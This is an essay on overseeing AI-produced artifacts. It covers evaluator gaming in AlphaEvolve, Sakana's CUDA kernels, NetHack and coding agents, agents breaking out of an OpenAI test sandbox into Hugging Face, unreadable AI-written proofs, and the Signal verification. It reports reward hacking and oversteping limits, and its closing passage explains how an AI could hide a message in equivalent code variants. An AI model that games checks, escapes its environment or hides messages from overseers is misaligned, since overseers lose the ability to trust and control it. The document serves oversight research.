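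An evaluator can also be designed to err on the safe side. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the aim is to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Georgiev and colleagues divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way through. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's best object, although they estimate the true volume at 1.84. They avoided standard geometry software because it accumulated errors that were hard to control.

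A numerical tolerance is sometimes harmless because a proof shows that an exact solution exists. The kissing number problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Numerical errors left a total overlap below about $10^{-20}$, small enough to prove that an exact arrangement exists. AlphaEvolve was also used to look for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere over which every polynomial in a large class has the same average as over the whole sphere. Any set with an error below $10^{-8}$ was accepted, and the proof that an exact solution lies nearby was left to future work. Under an artifact requirement, the 593-sphere arrangement would pass with its proof, but the new designs would not pass until they had one.

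Testing a finished artifact on cases that the search never saw can reveal flaws that the score misses. One problem the authors gave AlphaEvolve, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an $n \times n$ grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. They asked for a program that worked for every $n$, but scored it only when $n$ was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for all perfect squares, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent. A held-out test works only if the search gets no feedback from it. If people keep rejecting programs that fail the test and asking for new ones, the test becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can learn to pass it.

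Another test, suggested by the graph problem, is to try an evaluator on a solved problem first. A score better than the proven optimum shows that the evaluator has a fault. Without a proven optimum, a surprising result may instead mean that people have misunderstood the problem. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true for all polynomials whose roots sum to zero, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that more pairs worked. When they examined the polynomials it had returned, they realised they had not fully used the condition on the roots. Another mathematician later proved two inequalities that the group had conjectured from these results.

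An evaluator may still be exploitable even if earlier searches failed to exploit it. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon of the computer game NetHack. Earlier methods had often failed, but the reward function recorded a success for this agent 40 per cent of the time. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations. Nearby monsters then changed appearance at random, and the reward function recorded a success when one of them looked like the Oracle. None of the algorithms previously tested in this environment had found the trick. Dharna and colleagues conclude that people should continue to distrust an objective even after extensive testing.

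### Sakana's GPU code

An example outside mathematics is the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in February 2025. It uses a language model and evolutionary search to rewrite operations from PyTorch, a common software library for AI, as *CUDA kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics chips and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company claimed that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. The evaluation was supposed to check that each kernel gave correct results and to measure its speed.

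Outside users could not reproduce the gains. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one of them measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results", which should have been a warning. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, reports that a user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a statement of 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana confirmed the exploit and credited readers who had tested its kernels.

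The case partly supports the artifact requirement, because outsiders could discover the problem only by running and examining the kernels. But Sakana had also superficially met the requirement, since its code was readable and had passed an automatic check. The check ran alongside the code it was testing, so the code could interfere with it. Lean users prevent this kind of interference by exporting a proof to an inert file before checking it, but measuring a CUDA kernel's speed requires running it.

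Wafer, a start-up that evaluates GPU kernels written by language models, describes a related fault in which a kernel requests more fast memory than the chip provides and then reads whatever is stored beyond the limit. The results can be close enough to pass a test that allows small errors. Wafer therefore runs each kernel repeatedly on the same input and requires the outputs to match bit for bit, which they don't if the stray data changes between runs. A kernel that returned the same wrong answer every time would pass this test, so the evaluator still has to compare its output with a correct one.

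### How often agents do this

Researchers have also begun to test how readily coding agents game their evaluators. The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on programming tasks. Codex and Claude Code engaged in explicit reward hacking, and all three showed misaligned behaviour. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its collection of research engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the work. That study used the most hackable of METR's tasks, which was to make a training script run faster.

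These results don't give a rate that applies to other work. The frequency depends on the task and on how easy its evaluator is to exploit, and researchers can count only the cases they notice. A sudden rise in one score can alert them to a hack. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company's model Laguna M.1 gained 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, over a weekend of training. It reached about 64 per cent, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the developers suspected a hack and found one. They also list other hacks, including searching the web for reference solutions.

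An overseer also needs to know what share of passing artifacts are gamed, because those are the only artifacts the overseer sees. These studies usually try to measure the share of all attempts that are gamed. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task, solves it properly in 10 and games the evaluator in 5. One third of the passes are false. On a harder task, the agent might solve the problem properly only once and still game the evaluator 5 times, so five out of six passes would be false. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of a proper solution on harder tasks, even if gaming is no more common, and those are the tasks for which people most need an artifact requirement.

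### When reading the program helps

Reading a program did reveal a misleading score in at least one of AlphaEvolve's problems. Georgiev and colleagues wanted sets of $N$ whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, with $N$ about $\sqrt{p}$, that produce few different sums and few different products. In the best general constructions, the larger of these two counts is about $N^{3/2}$. For primes near a billion, where $N$ is roughly 32,000, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. After Google's Deep Think analysed the program, the researchers examined the construction further and concluded that its advantage came from features that matter at this size but become negligible for large $N$. The evaluator had measured every set correctly, so only understanding the construction could reveal this.

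A program can also contain traces of the evaluator. In one test, AlphaEvolve had to stack blocks to reach as far as possible over the edge of a table without falling. The evaluator, about 30 lines of code, contained a constant called `FLOAT_TOLERANCE`. AlphaEvolve returned the textbook solution, shifted back by `2 * FLOAT_TOLERANCE` to pass the stability test. This adjustment is harmless, but it shows that the program depends on how the evaluator works. In another problem, which asks for points on a sphere that are as far apart as possible, the programs often handled certain small numbers of points as special cases. A reader who knows which sizes the evaluator uses can check whether a program has special cases for exactly those sizes.

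In the graph and integral problems, reading the output would have helped much less. Each of AlphaEvolve's 100 lists described a real graph, so even someone who understood the lists perfectly would have found no error in them. The fault was in the straight lines the evaluator drew between them. People noticed both exploits because the scores were impossible. To find this kind of fault, they would do better to read the evaluator, which is often short and which people usually write themselves. They can look for every place where it rounds a number, samples a function or fills in values between measurements, and ask what a search could gain there.

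Most of these discoveries would be harder to make in a longer program. People can still search 100,000 lines automatically for the evaluator's constants or test sizes, although a capable author could disguise them. They can also run a long program on new inputs as easily as a short one. But analysing the sums and products required understanding the whole construction, which is unrealistic when nobody can read the full program. Georgiev and colleagues already found that some of AlphaEvolve's optimisation programs became long or obscure. They suggest prompting for shorter programs or giving the search less time.

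### Agents that left the test environment

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks. The models spent a lot of computing time looking for a way out of the isolated test environment instead of working on the tasks. They gained unrestricted internet access and then reached the benchmark's solutions in Hugging Face's production database. The post describes this as one of the worst cases of reward hacking so far, if not the worst.

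An artifact requirement would not have prevented this, because it assumes that a system affects the world only through the artifacts people accept. The break-in would still have happened if OpenAI had rejected every solution the agents submitted. OpenAI could also have received a correct, readable solution from an agent that had attacked another company along the way. The requirement therefore has to come with separate limits on what a system can do while it works, such as reliable isolation, restricted tools and monitoring that can stop a run. Better evaluators don't replace these limits. Keeping a benchmark's solutions outside the test environment to prevent gaming may even give an agent a reason to leave that environment.

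## Correct artifacts that people cannot read

Even when the evaluator is sound and nobody has gamed it, people can receive a correct artifact without knowing why it works. In mathematics in 2026, people sometimes worked out a full explanation in a few days, but in other cases they could explain almost nothing.

### A program that became a theorem

Geordie Williamson describes the hypercube program in *AI and humanity's long conversation*. He and four colleagues wanted to find the largest hypercube (a square, a cube or the equivalent shape in more dimensions) in a network whose points are all the orderings of $n$ objects. Two orderings are linked if swapping two objects turns one into the other. The hypercube's corners must have no links between them other than its own edges.

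One easy method is to put the objects in pairs and either swap each pair or leave it alone. Four objects make two pairs, which give four orders that form a square. This method reaches a dimension of only about $n/2$. Counting gives an upper limit, because a hypercube of dimension $d$ has $2^d$ corners and there are only $n!$ orders, so

$$d \leq \log_2(n!),$$

which grows like $n \log n$. For 50 objects, the easy method gives 25 and the limit is 214.

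The team scored programs on the average dimension they reached for $n$ from 10 to 50. FunSearch found larger hypercubes than they expected, and an internal version of AlphaEvolve then found a much better program overnight. The program seemed to work for every $n$, but they didn't know why. They studied the code for several days and arrived at a natural construction that covers every $n$, not just the 41 sizes the evaluator could test. Its dimension grows like $n \log n$, within a constant factor of the limit.

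Readers got less from FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues could describe the main strategy in words. The standard best-fit rule puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. The evolved rules do this only if the item almost fills the bin, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more space. Suppose two open bins have 5 and 8 units free and the next item takes 4. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves 1 unit there, which may be too little for any later item. An evolved rule might use the second bin and leave 5 and 4 units, both still useful.

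This description doesn't explain the particular numbers in the code, such as how tight a fit has to be. A reader who understands the strategy can guess that a steady supply of 1-unit items would remove its advantage, but would have to run the program to find out how well it handles a new mix of sizes.

### The Navier–Stokes manuscript

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that one of the company's internal systems had found such a breakdown in a fluid pushed by a smooth external force. OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof.

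Mathematicians believed the result mainly because of the Lean proof. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the formal check had given them confidence in it. By 20 September, Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, had looked for but not found an announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms and confirmed that it stated the right problem. Two days later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quoted Javier Gómez-Serrano, a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study, as saying that the code compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct. Compiling the code answers only one of Buzzard's four questions, so the community may have been more confident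 than the checks published by outsiders justified.

Reading the manuscript was much harder. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink doubted that anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper", though he had been working on a rival solution and was in a public dispute with OpenAI.

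Gómez-Serrano's complaint was more specific. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* includes a physical description of the blowup and an 18-page outline of the proof, but he said that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place feeds into others.

At least two specialists soon worked through the argument. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University rewrote it in two papers, which they describe as a "readable and accessible" account with no original mathematical contribution. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) covered the underlying flow in September, and *Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) completed the account in November.

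### The idea behind the proof

The construction starts with a swirl that shrinks towards a point and speeds up as it shrinks. If it collapses at time 1, then shortly before the collapse its top speed at time $t$ is at least

$$c\,(1-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\delta$ is a positive number below 1/200. Each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, this lower bound rises slightly more than tenfold. The total energy stays bounded because the fast region keeps getting smaller.

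The swirl alone does not solve the problem, because sustaining it would take an external force that also becomes infinite, and the problem allows only smooth forces. The proof therefore adds small, rapid oscillations, called pulses, in a ring around the axis. Suppose a pulse moves fluid outwards at speed $a\cos\varphi$ and around the axis at speed $b\cos\varphi$. Over a full cycle, each speed averages to zero, but their product averages to $ab/2$. The pulse thus carries momentum across the ring without producing an average flow, and this transport can replace the external force.

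Pulses can't supply momentum in every direction. The momentum a pulse carries depends on the square of its speed, so reversing the pulse doesn't change that momentum. The proof uses two families of pulses, which together can supply momentum only in directions between their own. The original swirl therefore has to be designed so that its missing force points in one of these directions. Lei and Ren call this the admissible cone condition. It takes up much of Part I, although the reason for it lies in the pulses of Part II. Gómez-Serrano had asked for this kind of connection.

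The first pulses leave errors, and correcting these may require momentum in a direction outside the cone. The proof keeps the original pulses and adds smaller ones on top. In a simplified form, if $p$ is the size of the original pulse and $v$ the size of the addition,

$$(p+v)^2 = p^2 + 2pv + v^2.$$

Because $v$ can be negative, the middle term can correct an error in either direction. The last term is small enough to leave for the next round. Repeated rounds reduce the errors until the remainder is smooth enough to serve as the external force that the problem allows.

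Lei and Ren also identify details that the proof doesn't need. In one region, the speed of the swirl contains the factor $a_*/(1+Z^2)$, where $Z$ measures height and $a_*$ is a constant, but Part II needs only a smooth factor that stays above some positive number. They also simplified the proof, for example by reconstructing the pressure only once in each round, where OpenAI's version also does so at intermediate steps. Someone who had only followed the manuscript line by line would struggle to make such changes, so they are good evidence that Lei and Ren understood it, though not that many other people did.

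The readable version is also longer than the original. The two papers together are more than 280 pages long, so a limit on length would not have made OpenAI's proof more legible.

### What people read and what Lean checked

Lei and Ren worked from OpenAI's written proof, but Lean checked a different one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes where the two differ. One lemma in the manuscript controls the first $m$ derivatives of a function by using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code uses $m+5$, so it is slightly weaker, though the extra derivative may be harmless because the functions are infinitely differentiable. For another estimate, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

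They also show how translation into Lean can hide a mistake. They asked ChatGPT to translate a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The statement is true, but the proof wrongly factorises the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT's Lean version used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and compiled. Someone who knew only that the code compiled could wrongly conclude that the written proof was sound.

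Bastounis and colleagues argue that OpenAI's manuscript needs the same peer review as any other paper, though they don't claim it contains an error. They also argue that, because prose can be ambiguous, any general method for faithfully translating mathematical prose into code would have to solve a harder problem than deciding whether programs stop. This rules out a perfect translator for every text, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

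OpenAI therefore supplied one document that a machine could check and another that people were supposed to read. An artifact requirement should include a link between them, such as a text in which every lemma is labeled with the Lean theorem that proves it. Without that link, only human readers can confirm that the text is correct. Lei and Ren's rewriting gives some assurance that the Navier–Stokes manuscript is correct, but their version is a new text that also needs checking.

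### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

Alpöge published his 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. According to Hindustan Times, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of mathematical transformations. In a footnote, Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Four days later he wrote on X that the code compiles but "is full of garbage", and that he should have cleaned it up first.

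The code's 17,374,215 lines would fill about 347,000 pages at 50 lines per page. Reading it at one minute per page would take almost three years of full-time work, and a minute is far too short to understand a page of Lean. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Readers therefore need to know which small part of the code contains the ideas, and so far nobody can tell them. Understanding AI expected mathematicians to spend months studying the proof, and reported that its length, breadth and rough state made it impossible to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

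Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann Hypothesis, so a bare confirmation added little to what they already believed. Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but said people had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Terence Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge suspects that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that the difficulty comes from how mathematicians currently set up the problem.

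Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to publish a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago who tells his students that understanding is the goal, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, and argued that Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

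Conrad thinks an author should understand a proof before publishing it. Calegari thinks a correct proof is a useful starting point for other people even if its author can't explain it. An artifact requirement doesn't have to settle this dispute, but it shouldn't rely on Conrad's standard as a safeguard, because even an AI system that fully understands its own proof may be unable or unwilling to explain it to people. Overseers need evidence that a human reader understands the artifact.

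Mathematicians were also reading a rival proof of about 900 pages, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance. He had shared it with others months earlier, but was still writing when Alpöge published. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's proof within hours of Alpöge's release. Readers can ask Masullo about a page they don't understand, though the page may be wrong. The steps in Alpöge's code are known to be valid, but there may be nobody who can explain what a given step is for.

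### Earlier proofs that nobody could read in full

Mathematicians had met this problem before AI systems wrote proofs. The four colour theorem is the claim that any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced it to thousands of cases and had a computer check them. Williamson quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over this proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and reflected "a continuing desire for *human understanding*".

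Another example concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The problem is to colour each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Anyone can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, but the proof that no colouring works for 7,825 takes up 200 terabytes. It contains no explanation that a person could remember of why the limit falls there.

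In these cases, the human authors understood the plan. Appel and Haken could explain why their list of cases was enough, and a computer did only the repetitive part. The same was true of the Kepler conjecture, although its referees could not check every detail. But OpenAI's agents produced both the plan and the details of the Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge supplied only part of the plan for the Riemann proof.

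Williamson explains the change with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. For centuries mathematicians used proof as a measure of understanding, because people rarely had a proof they didn't understand. AI companies can now target proofs directly. This resembles evaluator gaming, except that nobody has cheated. The proofs are valid, which is what Lean's kernel is supposed to check, but people had also relied on proofs to provide understanding.

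### Proof digestion

Tao uses the term *proof digestion* for turning a correct proof into ideas that people can understand and reuse. Lei and Ren's papers are an example. Similarly, Zheng's notes, *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026), explain a construction, apparently OpenAI's, in which the flow of a fluid without viscosity breaks down with no external force. Sang-il Oum wrote an exposition of OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks.

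| Artifact | Release | Human explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle double cover proof | 9 July 2026 | Oum's exposition, the same month |
| Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September | Lei and Ren's two papers, September and November |
| Refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis | October | O'Donnell's paper, by 28 October |
| Riemann Hypothesis proof | 20 November | A four-page note, parts of which its author had not mastered |

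For three of these four proofs, experts wrote an explanation within about three months. This is encouraging, but these are famous results that many people wanted to understand. Nobody has the same incentive to explain an obscure lemma or a routine piece of software. The experts also already knew the field and could recognise its techniques in the proofs. Lei and Ren, for example, connect the pulses to a long line of earlier work that used oscillations to produce a required average stress.

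AI help has had mixed results. In the AlphaEvolve study, Deep Think's analysis helped researchers see why a construction of sums and products looked better than it was. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies between one lemma in the Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean version. It found the extra derivative in under three and a half minutes and gave the relevant line numbers. Searching a very large body of code for a few lines is tedious for people, but the researchers could verify the answer by reading the lines it identified.

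AI-written explanations are harder to rely on. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a correct proof about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that are unchanged when rows and columns trade places. The theorem says that if you multiply such a matrix $A$ by itself and add up the diagonal entries, the total is never negative. The proof they supplied first rewrites the matrix so that only its diagonal entries are non-zero. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the chatbot returned a different one, which uses the original entries:

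$$\operatorname{tr}(A^2) = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}a_{ji} = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2 \geq 0.$$

The new proof is valid and arguably simpler, and a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true might prefer it. But an AI system asked to explain an unreadable artifact could make the same kind of substitution and clearly explain something else. This would often be welcome for a theorem but dangerous for software, because people would have understood a different program from the one that runs.

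No one in these cases measured how well readers understood a proof after using AI. Researchers could test this by asking readers which assumptions they could weaken, or where the argument would fail if someone changed a step. Lei and Ren's remark about the factor $a_*/(1+Z^2)$ is the sort of answer researchers would look for, and someone could then check whether the proof still holds after the change.

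### What an overseer loses

People may lose nothing by acting on an unreadable proof if the specification covers everything they rely on. In the 1970s Gary Miller published a test for whether a number is prime. His proof that the test is always correct and fast assumed a generalisation of the Riemann Hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's Lean file proves that generalisation too, so people can now use the test without that assumption. They don't need to understand any of the file's 17 million lines, because Miller's argument uses only the theorem's statement.

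Most programs do more than their specification mentions, so people who cannot read a program lose a chance to discover that its specification was incomplete. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a delivery scheduler and requires a proof that every parcel the scheduler accepts arrives within two days. The scheduler could meet this requirement by refusing all parcels to remote villages. In a 20-line program, a reader would probably notice the line that rejects long distances and realise that the company had forgotten to require service to every address. In a program too long to follow, the proof would still be valid, but the same line could go unnoticed until customers complained.

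Overseers also lose the ability to predict what will happen outside the cases a theorem covers. According to Zheng's notes on the fluid without viscosity, the argument gives a latest possible time for the breakdown, but not its exact time or place. The notes also include the caveat that they do not establish whether the breakdown would survive a small change in the starting flow. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the theorem might assume it would. People can easily make the same mistake with a control program for a power station if they know that it works at the settings they specified but don't know which of those settings it depends on.

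The longest-lasting loss when overseers can't read an artifact is that they don't learn from it. FunSearch's users read one program, found a symmetry and wrote a better search. Lei and Ren now know which parts of the Navier–Stokes proof depend on each other, and could use that knowledge to judge the next proof of this kind or to question a doubtful specification. People who only know that an artifact passed its checks don't gain such knowledge. As the systems they oversee come to rely on ideas from earlier artifacts, these people would have to write specifications in a field they understand less and less.

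The number of artifacts may make this worse. If a specialist needed a month to digest each of the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released in October, reading them all would take one person roughly 60 years. Mathematicians can share the work, and many of the papers may take less than a month. But AI systems can produce new proofs faster than people can train new specialists, and a company has far fewer people to oversee its software than the world has mathematicians. Those overseers may have to accept only as many artifacts as they can digest, or choose which ones to use without understanding them.

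## What a passed check leaves unsettled

A valid proof of the right statement settles whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, whoever wrote the proof and whatever their motives. But a program proved to meet its specification can still cause trouble, because running it has effects that the specification may not cover.

A general-purpose AI system recently converted zlib, a widely used data compression library, to Lean and proved that compressing any file smaller than about a billion bytes and then decompressing it gives back the original. Users of a compression library need this property, but a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also puts no limit on the time or memory the program uses.

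A longer theorem could cover file size and running time, but it would still be about a description of the program. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof about software depends on, including the chosen property, a model, assumptions, and a match between the formal version and the system people run. A kernel can't check whether people chose the right property or whether the model is accurate.

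### Code that comes with a proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) described how a computer could safely run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory locations a program may read or change. The stranger sends machine code with a proof that the code obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the code what the proof must establish, then checks the proof.

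Suppose an instruction reads entry $i$ of a table with $n$ entries, numbered from 0. The computer generates the condition $0 \leq i < n$, and the proof has to show that this holds every time the instruction runs. If someone tampers with the code in transit, the computer generates conditions for the altered code, and the old proof usually fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code obeys the policy too.

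Necula and Peter Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic to pass on. The filters needed no safety checks while running, so they could run at full speed inside the operating system. But the policy covered hazards such as forbidden memory access, not which packets a filter should accept, so a filter that rejected every packet could have passed the check.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

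In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a much more ambitious proof about compiled code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit Arm processors, so people don't have to trust the compiler that produced the code.

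One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. In a simplified version of the method, the two phones calculate each new key from the previous one,

$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i),$$

and delete the old key. The function $H$ is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so a thief who copies $k_{10}$ can work out $k_{11}$ but not $k_9$. To shut the thief out of later messages as well, the phones regularly mix fresh secrets into the calculation. This gives post-compromise security, another of the properties that the agents proved.

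According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents began by writing Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. The team and its agents then drafted specifications for Signal's cryptography. The proofs came in two parts:

- About 1.2 million lines check the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol.
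- About 5.3 million lines show that the compiled program behaves as the specifications require.

For the program to be secure, the protocol must be secure and the program must follow it correctly. A secure protocol doesn't help if the program fails to delete old keys.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the total at over three million lines of proof, while the paper gives about 6.5 million. Nobody could read that much carefully, but Lean's kernel checked the proofs. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, or one line for every 250 lines of proof if the total is 6.5 million. At 50 lines per page, those lines would fill 520 pages. A small team can read that, though it is far longer than the two-line definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that Mathlib already contained.

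Human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents also audited the work and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for a second look by people. If this means 1 per cent of all the Lean code, that is roughly 65,000 lines. Flags save reviewers' time, but an overseer who doesn't trust the agents shouldn't let them choose which specifications people read. An agent that had weakened a definition could leave it out of the flagged 1 per cent, and the kernel would still accept the proofs that use it.

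The researchers also tested whether their specifications could catch real faults by restoring two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the tool showed that these older versions of the protocol could not be formally verified. On its own, a failure to find a proof might mean only that the agents gave up. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a stronger result, machine-checked proofs that each bug violated a security theorem. The theorems therefore rule out some real mistakes, but the researchers tested only two bugs and knew about both in advance.

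The team wrote in their paper, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They spent most of their effort on specifications. Writing these for real code was also a "stress test for the literature", which suggests that published descriptions of the protocol were not always precise enough to use directly.

### What the Signal proof assumes

According to EconoTimes, the researchers verified a small command-line program linked with libsignal, and covered only the setup of one-to-one sessions and the exchange of messages in them. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats and Signal's phone apps among the parts they did not verify. The result is therefore narrower than the complete formal proof of Signal's encryption code that Tom's Hardware calls it. The table shows what these limits mean for some possible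 failures.

| Possible failure | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The compiler introduces an error that breaks forward secrecy in the tested program | Yes, because the proof is about the compiled code |
| A thief steals today's keys and uses them to read last week's messages | Yes, if the assumptions about the cryptography hold |
| A phone generates keys that an attacker can guess | No, because the proof excludes key generation |
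| An attacker learns a secret from how long a calculation takes | No, because the proof excludes side channels |
| The app copies a message elsewhere after decrypting it | No, because the proof doesn't cover the app |
| A user accepts an impostor's identity key | No, because people have to check whose key it is |

Suppose a faulty random number generator on a phone could produce only a million different keys. An attacker could try them all in moments and read the conversation, even though the verified program would handle each weak key exactly as its specification requires.

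Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof represents low-level cryptographic components by contracts, which state what each component is supposed to do. If a component doesn't do what its contract states, the theorem no longer applies to the real program. EconoTimes reports that the researchers proved most properties against attackers with ordinary computers, under explicit assumptions about how hard the cryptography is to break. Against a future quantum computer, they proved only the secrecy of the initial handshake, in a symbolic model. Such models assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, so they can reveal mistakes in how a protocol uses encryption but not weaknesses in the encryption itself.

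The assumption about users comes up in any analysis of Signal. In a separate project, Symbolic Software (2026) modelled the protocol with its own tool, Verifpal. All six security properties it tested failed when an attacker could replace both users' long-term identity keys. Symbolic Software considers this the correct result, since frequently changing keys doesn't help if the keys belong to the wrong person. Signal lets two users compare a number to confirm each other's identity, but a proof about the library can't ensure that they do.

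Another assumption is that the description of the processor matches what real chips do, including any chip with a manufacturing defect. The same applies to seL4, a small operating system core that engineers have verified in unusual depth. In August, Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that seL4 prevents applications on AArch64 from learning information without authorisation, and linked to a list of the assumptions behind this claim. Such a list is useful to an overseer because somebody can test each item.

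Ordinary testing can catch mistakes in the specification itself. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software with proofs in SPARK, a language for verified programs. While implementing SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, an agent swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The code passed every proof obligation and completed the opening handshake, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used and independently written implementation. The proofs evidently didn't require the field order in the SSH standard.

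Apple also used both proofs and tests for its cryptographic software. The company explains in a CyberScoop article that it could not formally verify every aspect of the code and used conventional tests for the rest. An artifact requirement should therefore include tests against independent software as well as a proof, especially if the same AI system helped write the specification.

### Choosing among valid artifacts

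Even a complete specification may leave the system with a choice. Suppose $N$ different artifacts satisfy it and the system can submit any of them. By choosing one, the system controls up to

$$\log_2 N$$

bits of what people receive. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. For a million valid artifacts this comes to about 20 bits.

A program can have that many versions. If it contains 20 additions, its author can write each one as `a + b` or `b + a`. This gives $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ programs that calculate the same results for whole numbers and pass the same check. The author could use the order of the additions to encode a word of four letters. Another copy of the same AI system might recognise the encoded word, while a human reader would see ordinary arithmetic.

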